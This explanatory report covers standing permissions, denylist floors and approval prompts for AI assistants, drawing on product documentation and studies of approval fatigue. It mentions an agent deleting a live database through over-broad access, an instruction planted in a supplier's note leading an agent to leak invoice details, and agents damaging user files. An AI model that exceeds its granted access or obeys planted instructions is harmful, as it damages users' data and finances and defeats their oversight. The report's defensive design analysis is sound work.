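The test used only "always" and "never" answers, and 5,244 of the 7,563 were "always". Predicting "always" every time would therefore have scored 69.3%. The predictor scored slightly lower, 66.9%, when it had none of a person's earlier answers. Adding that person's answers about one to four earlier tasks raised its score to 77.7%.

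Once the software had some history, its predictions matched what people said they wanted fairly well. But the test left out every "ask me next time" answer, which made up more than half of the average participant's choices and probably included many of the difficult cases. The software also approved 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused. For payment details, it was right only 59.1% of the time, and its errors were usually refusals of requests that people would have allowed.

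Participants often shared more data than the task required, so even a perfect prediction of their choices could allow too much access. The study covered data access in imagined situations, so it doesn't show whether software could predict which emails or payments Ana would approve. Wu and colleagues leave the design of controls for revoking permissions to later work. On this evidence, an assistant could use predictions to suggest a rule, but Ana should decide whether to store it.

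### A rule broader than the user meant

Suppose the software stored the broad rule after Ana's click. The print shop writes that its prices have gone up by 8% and asks whether to start on her next order. The assistant replies, "Yes, please go ahead." The reply goes to the right supplier, and the rule allows it. Ana had only delivery dates in mind when she clicked, but she may now have agreed to a higher price.

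The software doesn't clearly show Ana what the rule would allow before she saves it. As a safeguard, it could apply the proposed rule to last month's drafts and show her which ones it would have sent without asking. If she saw a reply about prices among them, she could exclude that kind of message.

A broad permission can do far more damage when the tool is more powerful. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during development work. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems, which the task didn't need. They also cite it as an example of permissions growing over time, but their account of the cause better fits a single grant that was too broad from the start.

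### A rule that outlives its reason

Ana allowed the replies because she had an order in progress. By March the order is complete and she uses another print shop, but the rule still allows replies to the old shop's address. If the old shop asks in June whether she would be a reference for a new customer, the assistant can answer for her without asking her first.

This failure can occur even when the tool call is unchanged. The tool and recipient are still the ones she approved, but the order that led her to approve them has ended. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found the same general problem across eight production agents and concluded that more precise matching reduces it but does not eliminate it.

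*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information over time, found that only 72 dealt with authority. It describes many ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them when circumstances change, make them expire, or check after an action whether the permission behind it was still current.

### Harmless rules that combine

Ana may also create a problem by combining permissions that are each reasonable. Suppose she lets the assistant read five sources without asking: her email, work chat, calendar, documents and accounting records. She also lets it send information through four channels: email, chat messages, shared links and web forms.

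She has granted nine permissions, but information from any of the five sources can leave through any of the four channels, which makes 20 possible routes. One route leads from her accounting records to a web form, although she never saw a prompt about sending financial data to a website.

The number of routes grows faster than the number of permissions. If Ana adds a sixth source, she grants one more permission and opens four more routes. With ten sources and eight channels, she would have 18 permissions and 80 routes. Many of these routes would be useful, such as copying an invoice number from her accounts into an email to a client. The number of routes shows how much the permissions make possible, but not how likely a leak is.

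Checking each permission separately can't solve this, because reading the accounts and filling in a form are both allowed. The software has to track what the assistant has already read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and uses it to reject prohibited combinations of actions. With a similar rule, once Ana's assistant had opened her accounts, it could ask her before sending anything outside her business.

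Such a rule works best when sessions are short. An assistant that looks through every connected account several times a day soon has all five sources in its history. Ana would then be prompted again for almost every outgoing message.

### Shorter, narrower and easier to remove

An expiry date most directly addresses rules that stay in force after the reason for them has ended. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats a time limit as one possible condition on a permission, like a region. For Ana, "while this order is open" would fit better than a fixed date, provided the software can tell when the order closes. A date is easier to enforce and can serve as a backstop. But a rule that expires after 30 days can still do harm on the second day, and frequent renewals would bring back the prompts Ana wanted to avoid.

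Software could also remove rules that have not matched anything for some time. OpenClaw already records when each entry last matched, so it has the data to do this. However, a rule that lets through an unwanted reply every week would stay, because it is still in use.

Narrow defaults reduce the harm from the first day. The software can fill in every field from the action on the card and let Ana widen any she chooses. For the print shop, the default would allow replies to the same address through the same tool, with new text each time. If the defaults are too narrow, Ana will keep seeing prompts and may choose the broadest option just to stop them.

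*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes default standing permissions for routine tasks that have low stakes and are easy to reverse. Moving an email to a folder meets both conditions. A reply about a delivery has low stakes, but Ana can't take it back once it's sent, so the limits on its content have to keep the stakes low.

Per-task permissions limit what the assistant can combine. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes two levels of permission for agents that work on a schedule. The user signs a long-term permission with a maximum scope, a schedule and a fixed expiry date. The agent can't act on that permission directly, and the software uses it only to issue a short-lived permission for each run.

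Suppose Ana's software divides her nine permissions among three tasks. The first can read email and accounting records and send email. The second can read the calendar and chat and post in chat. The third can read documents, create shared links and fill in web forms. Each task has two routes, so Ana has six instead of 20, even though she still has five sources and four channels. This works only if the tasks can't pass information to one another, for instance through the assistant's memory. Dividing the permissions also makes the assistant less useful, since the task that answers email could no longer check her calendar.

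A readable list of permissions lets Ana find and correct mistakes. An entry could read, "Replies to the print shop about deliveries. No attachments. Ends 31 January. Used 14 times, most recently on Tuesday." OpenClaw's control screen shows when each entry was last used and lets the user remove it. Wang and colleagues also suggest warning users when their "always allow" choices have together substantially expanded what an agent can do. Ana could then learn that her next click would open five new routes, which she is unlikely to work out from a list of ten rules.

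Removing a rule also has to stop work already under way. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should cancel active credentials and stop pending automated actions, without forcing the user to close the account. If Ana removes the rule at 8:00, a reply scheduled for 9:00 should not go out. She can't unsend earlier replies, but the list should show her which ones the rule allowed.

Narrow defaults should come first among these remedies because they work even if Ana never opens the settings again. Expiry then limits how long a mistake can last, and per-task permissions matter more as she connects more accounts. Users need the list to revoke permissions, but it is weak as the main protection because few of them go back to narrow their rules.

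### Ana's rule in use

Ana replaces the broad rule with the narrow one from the table. On Monday, the print shop writes from its usual address to ask whether Thursday still works for the delivery. The assistant checks her calendar and replies without asking for her approval. On Tuesday, the shop asks her to accept the 8% price increase. She sees an approval card this time because the rule covers the shop's address but not this kind of request.

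On Wednesday, someone using the print shop's name but a new address asks her to confirm the changed bank details. The new address doesn't match the recipient in the rule, so the assistant has to ask before it replies. The rule covers only replies, so it doesn't allow the assistant to change her supplier records or pay the invoice.

An email from the shop's usual address asks whether the driver can leave the parcel with a neighbour. The assistant agrees without asking the user, because the standing permission covers short replies about deliveries with no attachment. It would do the same if someone else had taken over the shop's mailbox, because every field the permission checks would still match.

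## Which actions can no standing permission cover?

The denylist floor exists to prevent the assistant from making a mistake under a standing permission for payments that could empty Ana's business account. A similar mistake, such as wrongly agreeing to leave a parcel with a neighbour, would do little harm.

### Two levels in Claude Duet

Anthropic's Duet requires approval each time for some actions and prohibits others even with approval. Help Net Security reports that payments and account creation are among the actions that need approval each time. If a user approves a payment to a print shop in November, Duet still has to ask before it pays the December bill. Duet can't trade securities, move money between bank accounts, or access someone else's account, even if the user approves.

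The always-ask level protects Ana from a stored approval that no longer fits. She can still make a mistake at the new prompt, for example by approving a payment without noticing the account number. Forbidding the action removes that risk, but then Ana has to do the job herself.

The three bans probably have different reasons. Ana can't give permission on another person's behalf, so her approval doesn't settle whether the assistant may enter that person's account. She may risk her own savings and investments, but the likely concern is that one mistaken approval could move everything she has, and a completed trade or transfer is hard to reverse.

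### What a message may contain

Emailing a client is a routine action unless the email contains Ana's passport number. Duet therefore has separate limits on data, which apply to outgoing messages and to uploads through its browser.

| Information | May Duet send it? |
|---|---|
| Passwords and other credentials, full card and bank account numbers, government ID numbers | No, even if the user asks |
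| Other private information, such as health and financial details | Only with the user's explicit consent |

An instruction to send something can count as consent. If Ana writes, "Send my accountant last year's profit figures," Duet may treat her request as permission to share them.

Anthropic enforces these limits by instructing Duet not to share the information and by running a separate classifier, a model that checks what Duet is about to send for sensitive content. The company acknowledges that during the preview these checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages.

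Passwords entered at sign-in have stronger protection. When Duet needs to sign in to a website, Ana types her password into a form in the Claude app. The form encrypts it and sends it straight to the cloud browser, so the model never receives it and can't repeat it. But if Ana once emailed herself a password, Duet can read that email, and only the instruction and the classifier keep the password from going out again.

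The limit on bank account numbers could also cause problems for Ana. Freelancers often print their own account number on an invoice so that clients can pay them. Taken literally, the rule would stop Duet from sending such an invoice even if Ana asked it to. Sending invoices through Stripe with a payment link would avoid the problem, and The Paypers reports that Duet can send both invoices and payment links.

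### The floor comes before the permission

The software has to check the floor before it looks for a standing permission. In pseudocode, the decision takes a few lines:

```
decide(call):
    if call matches a forbidden action:
        refuse
    else if call matches an always-ask action:
        ask the user
    else if call matches a standing permission:
        run
    else:
        ask the user
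```

Suppose Ana has pressed "always allow" for everything in her accounting program, which can also make payments and transfers. The table shows what happens if a developer moves the check for standing permissions ahead of all the other checks.

| Tool call | Floor first | Permission first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt street name | Runs | Runs |
| Pay the print shop's invoice | Ana gets a prompt | Runs |
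| Transfer money to another bank account | The software refuses | Runs |

If the assistant checks the floor (the list of actions that no standing permission should cover) before it checks the permissions, it runs a permitted action without a prompt only if that action is not on the floor. If it checks the permissions first, it runs every permitted action without a prompt, including those on the floor. The floor then applies only to actions the user has never allowed, and most of those would have triggered a prompt anyway.

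A developer could easily overlook this fault because a new user has no standing permissions, so both orders give the same results at first. The difference appears once the user presses "always allow", and it grows with each new permission. Tests of a floor therefore need an account that already has broad permissions.

Other security software depends on the order of its rules too. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, evaluates its customers' rules in sequence, and its *Custom rules* explains that once a rule blocks a request, later rules don't run. Developers can make a floor less dependent on rule order by checking each call against every rule and applying the strictest result. OpenClaw resolves conflicts between its two settings files this way.

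Some designs have no always-ask level. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" with three stages: rules that deny, rules that allow, and a human who decides everything else. A developer could leave payments off both lists, and Ana would get a prompt for each payment, but the prompts would stop if she added an allow rule broad enough to include payments. The only other safeguard in this design is to deny payments altogether.

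A prompt for an action that always needs approval shouldn't offer an "always allow" button, because Ana could press it and reasonably expect no more prompts. OpenAI omits that button in ChatGPT's connected apps for actions that need additional safety review, according to its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. A saved approval also can't override the company's safety protections.

### How the products compare

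Even a single company can set different limits for different products. According to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Anthropic forbids its browser extension from making purchases or creating accounts. The extension also can't empty the bin or permanently delete emails. Duet can make purchases, create accounts and delete things if the user approves. The difference may be partly due to how each product pays. Duet can use a virtual card with its own approval step, but the extension works inside the user's browser, where shops may already have the user's card on file.

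OpenAI backs its approval rule for purchases by Dots with ChatGPT Wallet, which it introduced for some US subscribers in November. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The payment network issues a substitute card number for the purchase only after the user confirms, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). A model that skipped the prompt would have no card number to pay with. Meta's Muse uses a similar check for purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

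The wallet's biometric check and substitute card number protect only purchases made through the wallet. Tom's Guide points out that Dots can also make approved purchases with cards the user has saved on shopping sites. The approval rule still applies to those purchases.

| Product | Asks every time | Refuses even with approval | Who sets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Duet | Payments, account creation and certain other actions | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, entering someone else's account | Anthropic |
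| Claude in Chrome | Changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering potentially sensitive information | Purchases, account creation, permanent deletion, trades, changes to system files and others | Anthropic; administrators can block sites |
| Dots | Purchases | Some requests, though OpenAI's guide to app permissions gives no list | OpenAI; administrators and users can add rules |
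| Muse | Purchases | Not checked | Meta |
| OpenClaw (commands only) | Every command, if the user sets Ask to "always" | Every command, if the user sets Security to "deny" | The user |
| Google's Gemini agent | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not checked" marks a gap in the comparison and doesn't mean that the company has no rule.

The large companies' lists all include purchases, but are otherwise hard to compare because the companies describe them in different detail. OpenAI's guide lists sending messages, editing records, changing security settings and making purchases as examples of actions that *may* need additional review. ChatGPT users learn from the guide only that some requests may fail without a prompt, while Duet users can read in advance that a bank transfer won't go through.

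### Who sets the floor, and what enforces it

A vendor has to choose one minimum set of limits for all users, but administrators can add more for their organisation. In Claude in Chrome, they can block sites even if the user has allowed them. In ChatGPT, a workspace's restrictions take precedence over a member's saved approvals. Ana works alone, so she has no administrator. If a client gave her an account in its workspace, the client's limits would apply there.

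The connected service can impose a limit too. If Ana's mail provider allows ChatGPT only to read her email, no approval inside ChatGPT will let it send any.

Engadget reports that users can also give a Dot their own rules. A rule in ordinary language works only if the assistant follows it. Tom's Guide warns, in discussing privacy, that an instruction to a Dot doesn't restrict its access.

The most reliable way to ban an action is to make the assistant unable to perform it. When Anthropic let users connect bank accounts to Claude in November, it gave Claude no means of making payments or transfers. Mint's *Anthropic brings bank account connectivity to Claude* (2026) also reports that the connection supplies only the last four digits of an account number, so Claude can't leak the full number from that source even if a message persuades it to try.

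A software check is the next best option when the assistant needs the ability for other work. The software can compare a website with a blocklist, or refuse every call to a certain tool, without relying on the model's judgment. But it can't enforce every item on Anthropic's list for Claude in Chrome. The list forbids investment advice, which the model can give in its answer without a tool call. It also forbids carrying out instructions from emails or web content. A tool call to reschedule a meeting looks the same whether Ana wanted the change or a stranger's email prompted it, so a model has to work out where the instruction came from.

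The guide lists some actions that need explicit permission in every mode and others that Claude must never take. It doesn't explain how these limits apply in the "Skip all approvals" mode, where Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. Perhaps the model itself has to observe them. Users who need these limits to hold should avoid that mode.

Help Net Security reports Duet's three bans and its separate check on each action, but not which mechanism enforces the bans. Withholding the tool needed for a banned action would be much stronger than forbidding the action in the model's instructions, although both would look the same in a list of forbidden actions.

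### What the list leaves out

A denylist stops only the actions its author thought of. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder instead recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless a listed condition allows it.

If a designer leaves a legitimate action off an allowlist, the software refuses it, the user complains, and the designer adds it. When a dangerous action is missing from a denylist, the software runs it, and because legitimate work continues as usual, nobody has a reason to look for the fault until the damage appears.

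Standing permissions work like an allowlist, and the last line of the pseudocode is a fail-safe default because it sends any action that matches nothing to the user. Claude Code treats commands this way, and Anthropic's *Security*, a 2025 guide to the product, calls this "fail-closed matching". An omission from the floor therefore does no harm by itself. Suppose the floor left out mail-forwarding rules, which can send a copy of every incoming email to another address. Ana would still get a prompt before the assistant created one, unless she had already allowed every action in her mail program. An omission can do more harm when her stored permissions are broader.

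Settings that remove the final prompt take away this protection. ChatGPT has an "Allow all actions" option for some individual apps, but OpenAI labels it as elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. With that option on, supported actions run unless another limit stops them. The floor then has to include every dangerous action, the situation Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

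Developers could apply fail-safe defaults to the floor. They would list the kinds of action that a standing permission may cover, such as filing emails or adding private calendar entries, and require fresh approval for everything else. If they forgot to list a safe action, Ana would get an unnecessary prompt. ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" option comes close to this, since it approves only actions that OpenAI rates as low-risk. However, its safety depends on how OpenAI rates an action that nobody has assessed before.

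An assistant would then have to ask before every use of a new tool until someone classified it. Duet and Dots have thousands of apps available, so classifying them would be a lot of work, and users would have to answer the extra prompts in the meantime. Asking by default is still better for actions that send information, move money or change who has access. An assistant that can do nothing worse than file email into the wrong folder can safely rely on a shorter list of actions that always need approval.

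Claude Code asks for approval before running a suspicious command, even if the user has already put it on an allowlist. This can catch a dangerous command that nobody listed as dangerous, provided the software recognises it as suspicious.

### Rules about effects

The wording of an entry determines how much it covers. A floor that names the tool "send email" doesn't cover chat messages, shared links or web forms, which Ana's assistant can also use to send information. A floor that covers any action that sends data out of the account includes all four channels, as well as a calendar invitation that carries her notes to an outside guest.

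Claude Code has both kinds of rule. Its 2025 guide describes a blocklist for risky commands that fetch content from the web, such as curl and wget. The list doesn't cover other programs that can fetch web content until someone adds them. The guide also describes a rule that tools making network requests need approval by default. That rule covers a new tool as soon as the software knows that the tool uses the network.

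OpenAI's guide also defines risk by an action's effects. An action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. A rule based on effects, such as one covering any action that sends money out of the business, would include refunds, which a rule about purchases misses.

Effects are harder to recognise because the software has to decide before the action runs, and the tool call may not contain the relevant fact. Suppose the assistant adds Ana's cost figures to a document. The call contains only the document's name and the new text. If a client can already open the document, the client now has access to the figures, although the assistant sent nothing. The software would have to look up who can open the document before applying a rule about data leaving the account.

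Sensitive content is also hard to recognise. The work chat program Slack offers companies a scanner that looks for card numbers by matching each card network's format and then validating every match. Card numbers are fairly easy to validate because a fixed formula determines the last digit from the others, so a random number of the right length has only a one in ten chance of passing. Even so, Slack warns that its ready-made rules can miss targeted data and flag harmless text.

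Most private information has no such format. "I'm three months behind on the rent" contains no number to validate, yet it reveals a good deal about someone's finances. A model can recognise what the sentence means, but it can also get it wrong, so the rule is only as reliable as the model's judgment.

Developers can label each tool in advance according to whether it can send data, move money, change access or delete something. The software then uses those labels to decide which actions always need approval, and checks details such as the recipient where it can. If a tool has no label, or the software can't determine who has access to a document, it should assume the action could have one of these effects and ask.

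### The case against a high floor

Banning an action also prevents the assistant from doing legitimate tasks that require it. Ana moves part of her income to a savings account each month to set it aside for tax. The transfer is repetitive and easy to describe, so it would be a good task to delegate, but the Duet extension is banned from moving money between bank accounts. Its ban on permanent deletion would also stop her from having it clear old files from her bin.

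If Anthropic's models applied the ban on carrying out instructions from emails literally, it could block work that Ana wants done. Clients send her instructions all day, and she may want the assistant to act on some of them. When she asks it to make the corrections in a client's email, she is authorizing the changes, and the email only supplies the details. A rule that ignored this difference would make the assistant useless for much of her correspondence.

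Always-ask rules still let the work go ahead, but each one adds prompts. Anthropic says that too many requests "teach people to tap through them" and that it will keep adjusting when Duet asks. Huang and Zhou describe a related trade-off in classifying actions by reversibility and impact. Coarse categories block safe actions, but very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

Critics of strict floors can argue that frustrated users will move to less guarded tools. They may not need another product, since Claude in Chrome has a mode without approvals in the same menu as the safer ones. The argument is plausible, but the product guides contain no data on how many users switch or whether they do so because an action was refused. The risk of switching is a stronger reason to make safe work easier than to let an assistant trade securities.

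OpenAI now requires approval for every purchase, but it plans to let standing permissions cover routine ones. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, users will eventually be able to delegate these purchases within limits on spending, product category and time. This seems reasonable for printer paper, because the amounts are small and the limits cap the loss.

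Those three limits wouldn't be enough for supplier invoices. If Ana allowed up to €1,000 a month for printing, a €640 payment to a fraudster's account would satisfy all of them. The permission would also have to fix the recipient's account number and require her approval for any change to it.

### The payment to the new account

If Ana had allowed every action in her accounting program and the assistant believed the earlier email sent in the print shop's name, it would write two tool calls, one to replace the account number in her supplier records and one to pay the current invoice.

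If payments are on the floor, the payment brings up a prompt despite Ana's broad permission. Duet's rules, however, might forbid the payment altogether. Paying a supplier by bank transfer is a payment, which Duet may make with approval, but it also moves money from one bank account to another, which Duet may not do at all. The published summaries don't make clear which rule applies. Because the software checks forbidden actions first, it refuses a call that matches both entries, and Ana would have to make the transfer through her bank.

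The change to the supplier records matches neither entry. Ana has allowed every edit in the program that holds those records, so the change runs without a prompt. If her accounting program pays the print shop automatically each month, it will send the next payment to the new account. The assistant never writes a tool call for that payment, so a floor that covers only the assistant's own payments does not apply to it.

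A denylist entry for any action that changes where money will go would cover the edit. The software could recognise the edit because it changes the account number field, and corrections to a street name would still go through without a prompt. Ana would get a prompt before the account number changed, and the money would be safe if she stopped to read it.

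## Do people read what they approve?

A card about a changed account number protects Ana only if she reads it before she responds. Duet and Dots are a few months old, and there is little published evidence on how people answer their cards. Most of what we know comes from Claude Code, whose users are mainly programmers approving commands, and from older research on security warnings.

### What an approval rate can show

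In spring 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading.

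The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether people read the prompts. Suppose an assistant shows 1,000 prompts, ten of them harmful. A user who reads every prompt and rejects only those ten approves 99%, while a user who reads none and rejects 30 at random approves 97%.

| | Reads every prompt | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts rejected | 10 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 97% |
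| Harmful actions stopped | 10 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 on average |

The user who reads nothing rejects 3% of all prompts at random, so on average she rejects 3% of the harmful ones, and there is about a 74% chance that she rejects none of them. Yet her approval rate is lower than the other user's, so a company that looked only at approval rates would think she was the more careful of the two.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. People may have become less attentive, Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who rejected the most commands may have switched to another mode.

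The 39% for plans is more suggestive, because it shows that people don't approve everything Claude proposes. But someone can reject a plan because they would do the job differently, so the figure doesn't measure how often users spot something dangerous. To measure that, researchers have to show people a request known to be harmful and count how many refuse it.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

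The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked six that the reviewer had allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110. If these testers had checked everything the reviewer allowed, the number of blocked commands would have risen only from 937 to 943.

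The test has several limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code, paid for the study, and published it to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that a destructive command couldn't do much harm in a test environment. Knowing they were being evaluated could instead have made them more careful than usual.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but the article doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands people or the reviewer refused in this test, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

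All the prompts were about coding, so the 13.6% can't be applied to email. Recognising a dangerous command takes technical knowledge, which Ana doesn't need to notice that a quote is addressed to the wrong client. But a changed account number is much harder to notice than a command chosen for being clearly dangerous.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) finds the general result easy to believe, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real". He adds that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The comparison shows that people who answer prompt after prompt are bad at catching dangerous commands, but not how well someone would do with two or three prompts a day about their own money.

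### Emails, documents and purchases

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with requests closer to Ana's. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing. Half of the requests were harmful. Each of four groups of 20 volunteers saw a different kind of prompt.

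| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

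People made better decisions when the prompt gave them useful information, and they spent about twice as long on it. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a gain of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better.

Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, in a study where half the requests were harmful. Ana might go months without seeing a harmful request, which gives her less reason to stay alert. Refusals of harmless requests also matter more in ordinary use. At the best prompt's rates, a user who saw 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, would refuse seven or eight of the harmful ones and about 140 of the harmless ones.

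Fewer prompts didn't lead to better answers in Yan's simulated day of everyday errands. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the seven that nobody had requested. In another group, a model let eight actions through by itself, which left ten prompts, and participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Participants who had set their own rules saw 10.9 prompts on average and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. They saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the comparison can't show that setting rules made them careless.

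Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted. Among the participants who decided on every request, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling, so they evidently noticed some differences between requests. Still, 35% let it read their recent bank transactions, which the task didn't require. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, including the group that blocked the least.

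People can also supervise an agent by watching it work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks alone and supervised eight by watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator. They approved its actions by letting the recording play and objected by skipping ahead. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, supervision helped people avoid manipulative web pages but narrowed their attention and added mental effort. Ana would find it hard to supervise an agent this way all day.

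### Why attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something as it becomes familiar. In 2014, Anderson, Vance and colleagues observed it by scanning people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply as the warnings repeated. It also fell for repeated images of ordinary software, but by less. The researchers concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

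A year later, the team found a large drop after only the second viewing, according to the abstract quoted by the security writer Schneier (2015) in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*. It would therefore be far too late to start worrying about Ana's attention at her fiftieth approval card.

The effect also appears outside the scanner. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones, and found that they heeded permission warnings substantially less over time. In a related experiment over a five-day working week, attention declined overall but recovered at least partly between workdays.

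Many people don't read the prompt. In 2012, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory (*Android Permissions*). At the time, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of the survey respondents could answer all the questions about what the permissions meant. According to slides by a co-author, Egelman (2012), 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know the permissions existed.

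Those users had already chosen an app and had to get past the list before they could use it. Ana is in a similar position when she has asked for a reply and approving the card is the last step before it is sent. But an approval card is easier to judge than an Android permission, because it describes one action that is about to happen rather than what an app might do at some point.

Professional reviewers may change in the same way. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews, made over seven months, in which 400 people checked code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. In the same software projects, approval of code written by people fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards all code.

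The agents' code may have improved during those months, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. The researchers didn't measure quality directly and say they can't rule this out. Comments dropped most among reviewers whose approval rates rose. This could mean that those reviewers were paying less attention, but people also have less to say about better code.

### When users switch the prompts off

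Users who tire of approval prompts can avoid them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It also found that 62% had used the mode that skips all permission checks or pressed "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

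People approve everything automatically more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear (some reports fall into both groups). According to the paper, users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Reports of harm can't show how often automatic approval goes well, but these do show that prompts can lead people to turn them off.

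Experienced Claude Code users partly make up for this. Anthropic found that they also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so they seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic cautions that this requires enough technical skill and attention to notice a problem. It also requires being present, so Ana can't interrupt her assistant if it works while she is asleep. If she also turned off the prompts, she would have neither form of supervision.

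### Fewer prompts

The most direct remedy is to remove prompts that don't need a human answer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reported that a sandbox had cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. A sandbox is an enclosed environment where the agent can change files in its working folder and contact approved servers without asking. If it tries to reach anything else, the user gets a prompt.

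A sandbox reduces the number of prompts, as a broad standing permission does, while also limiting the damage an agent can do. If the agent misunderstands its task, it can spoil the files in the sandboxed folder but can't send them to an outside server.

Removing harmless prompts also raises the share of the remaining ones that are harmful. If an 84% cut removed only harmless prompts from the earlier 1,000, 160 would remain, and one in 16 would be harmful instead of one in 100. Ana would have more reason to read each one, but she still might not. In Yan's group with ten prompts, seven concerned actions nobody had requested, and people still approved almost half of those. Anthropic's 84% is a reduction in the number of prompts and doesn't measure how well people answered the rest.

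A sandbox would probably reduce prompts less for an email assistant. Most steps in a coding task can stay inside one folder, but replying to a client or paying a supplier always reaches someone outside. The sandbox could cover preparation, such as reading attachments, comparing invoices and writing drafts. Ana would then get one prompt when the finished reply is ready to send.

For actions that the user can undo, Yan suggests replacing the prompt with a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has cancelled it. This would suit moving a private calendar entry but not making a payment, because doing nothing would count as approval.

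### Approving a plan

A plan lets the user make one decision at the start of a task instead of twenty along the way. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, perhaps because a plan is in ordinary language and arrives while they are still thinking about the task, though Anthropic didn't test the reason. It also didn't plant harmful steps in plans, so these figures don't measure whether users would have caught them.

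The harder problem is that a plan describes work that hasn't happened yet. Wang and colleagues point out that new sub-goals appear during a task, outside circumstances change, and the agent has to replan. Suppose Ana approves this plan on Monday morning: "Collect this month's invoices, check them against my orders, and pay the ones that are due." At least four things could happen that she had no way of judging when she agreed:

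- The assistant finds new information. The email with the print shop's changed account number turns up among the invoices.
- It needs an extra step. One invoice is locked with a password, so the assistant searches her old mail for it.
- Circumstances change. Ana complains to a supplier about a faulty delivery at noon and no longer wants to pay that bill.
- Steps combine into something she had ruled out.

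Hossain and colleagues give an example of the last problem. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into the report. The agent then asks the user to approve sending the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all as expected, and the step would have looked right in any plan. The user can't see the problem without knowing what went into the file.

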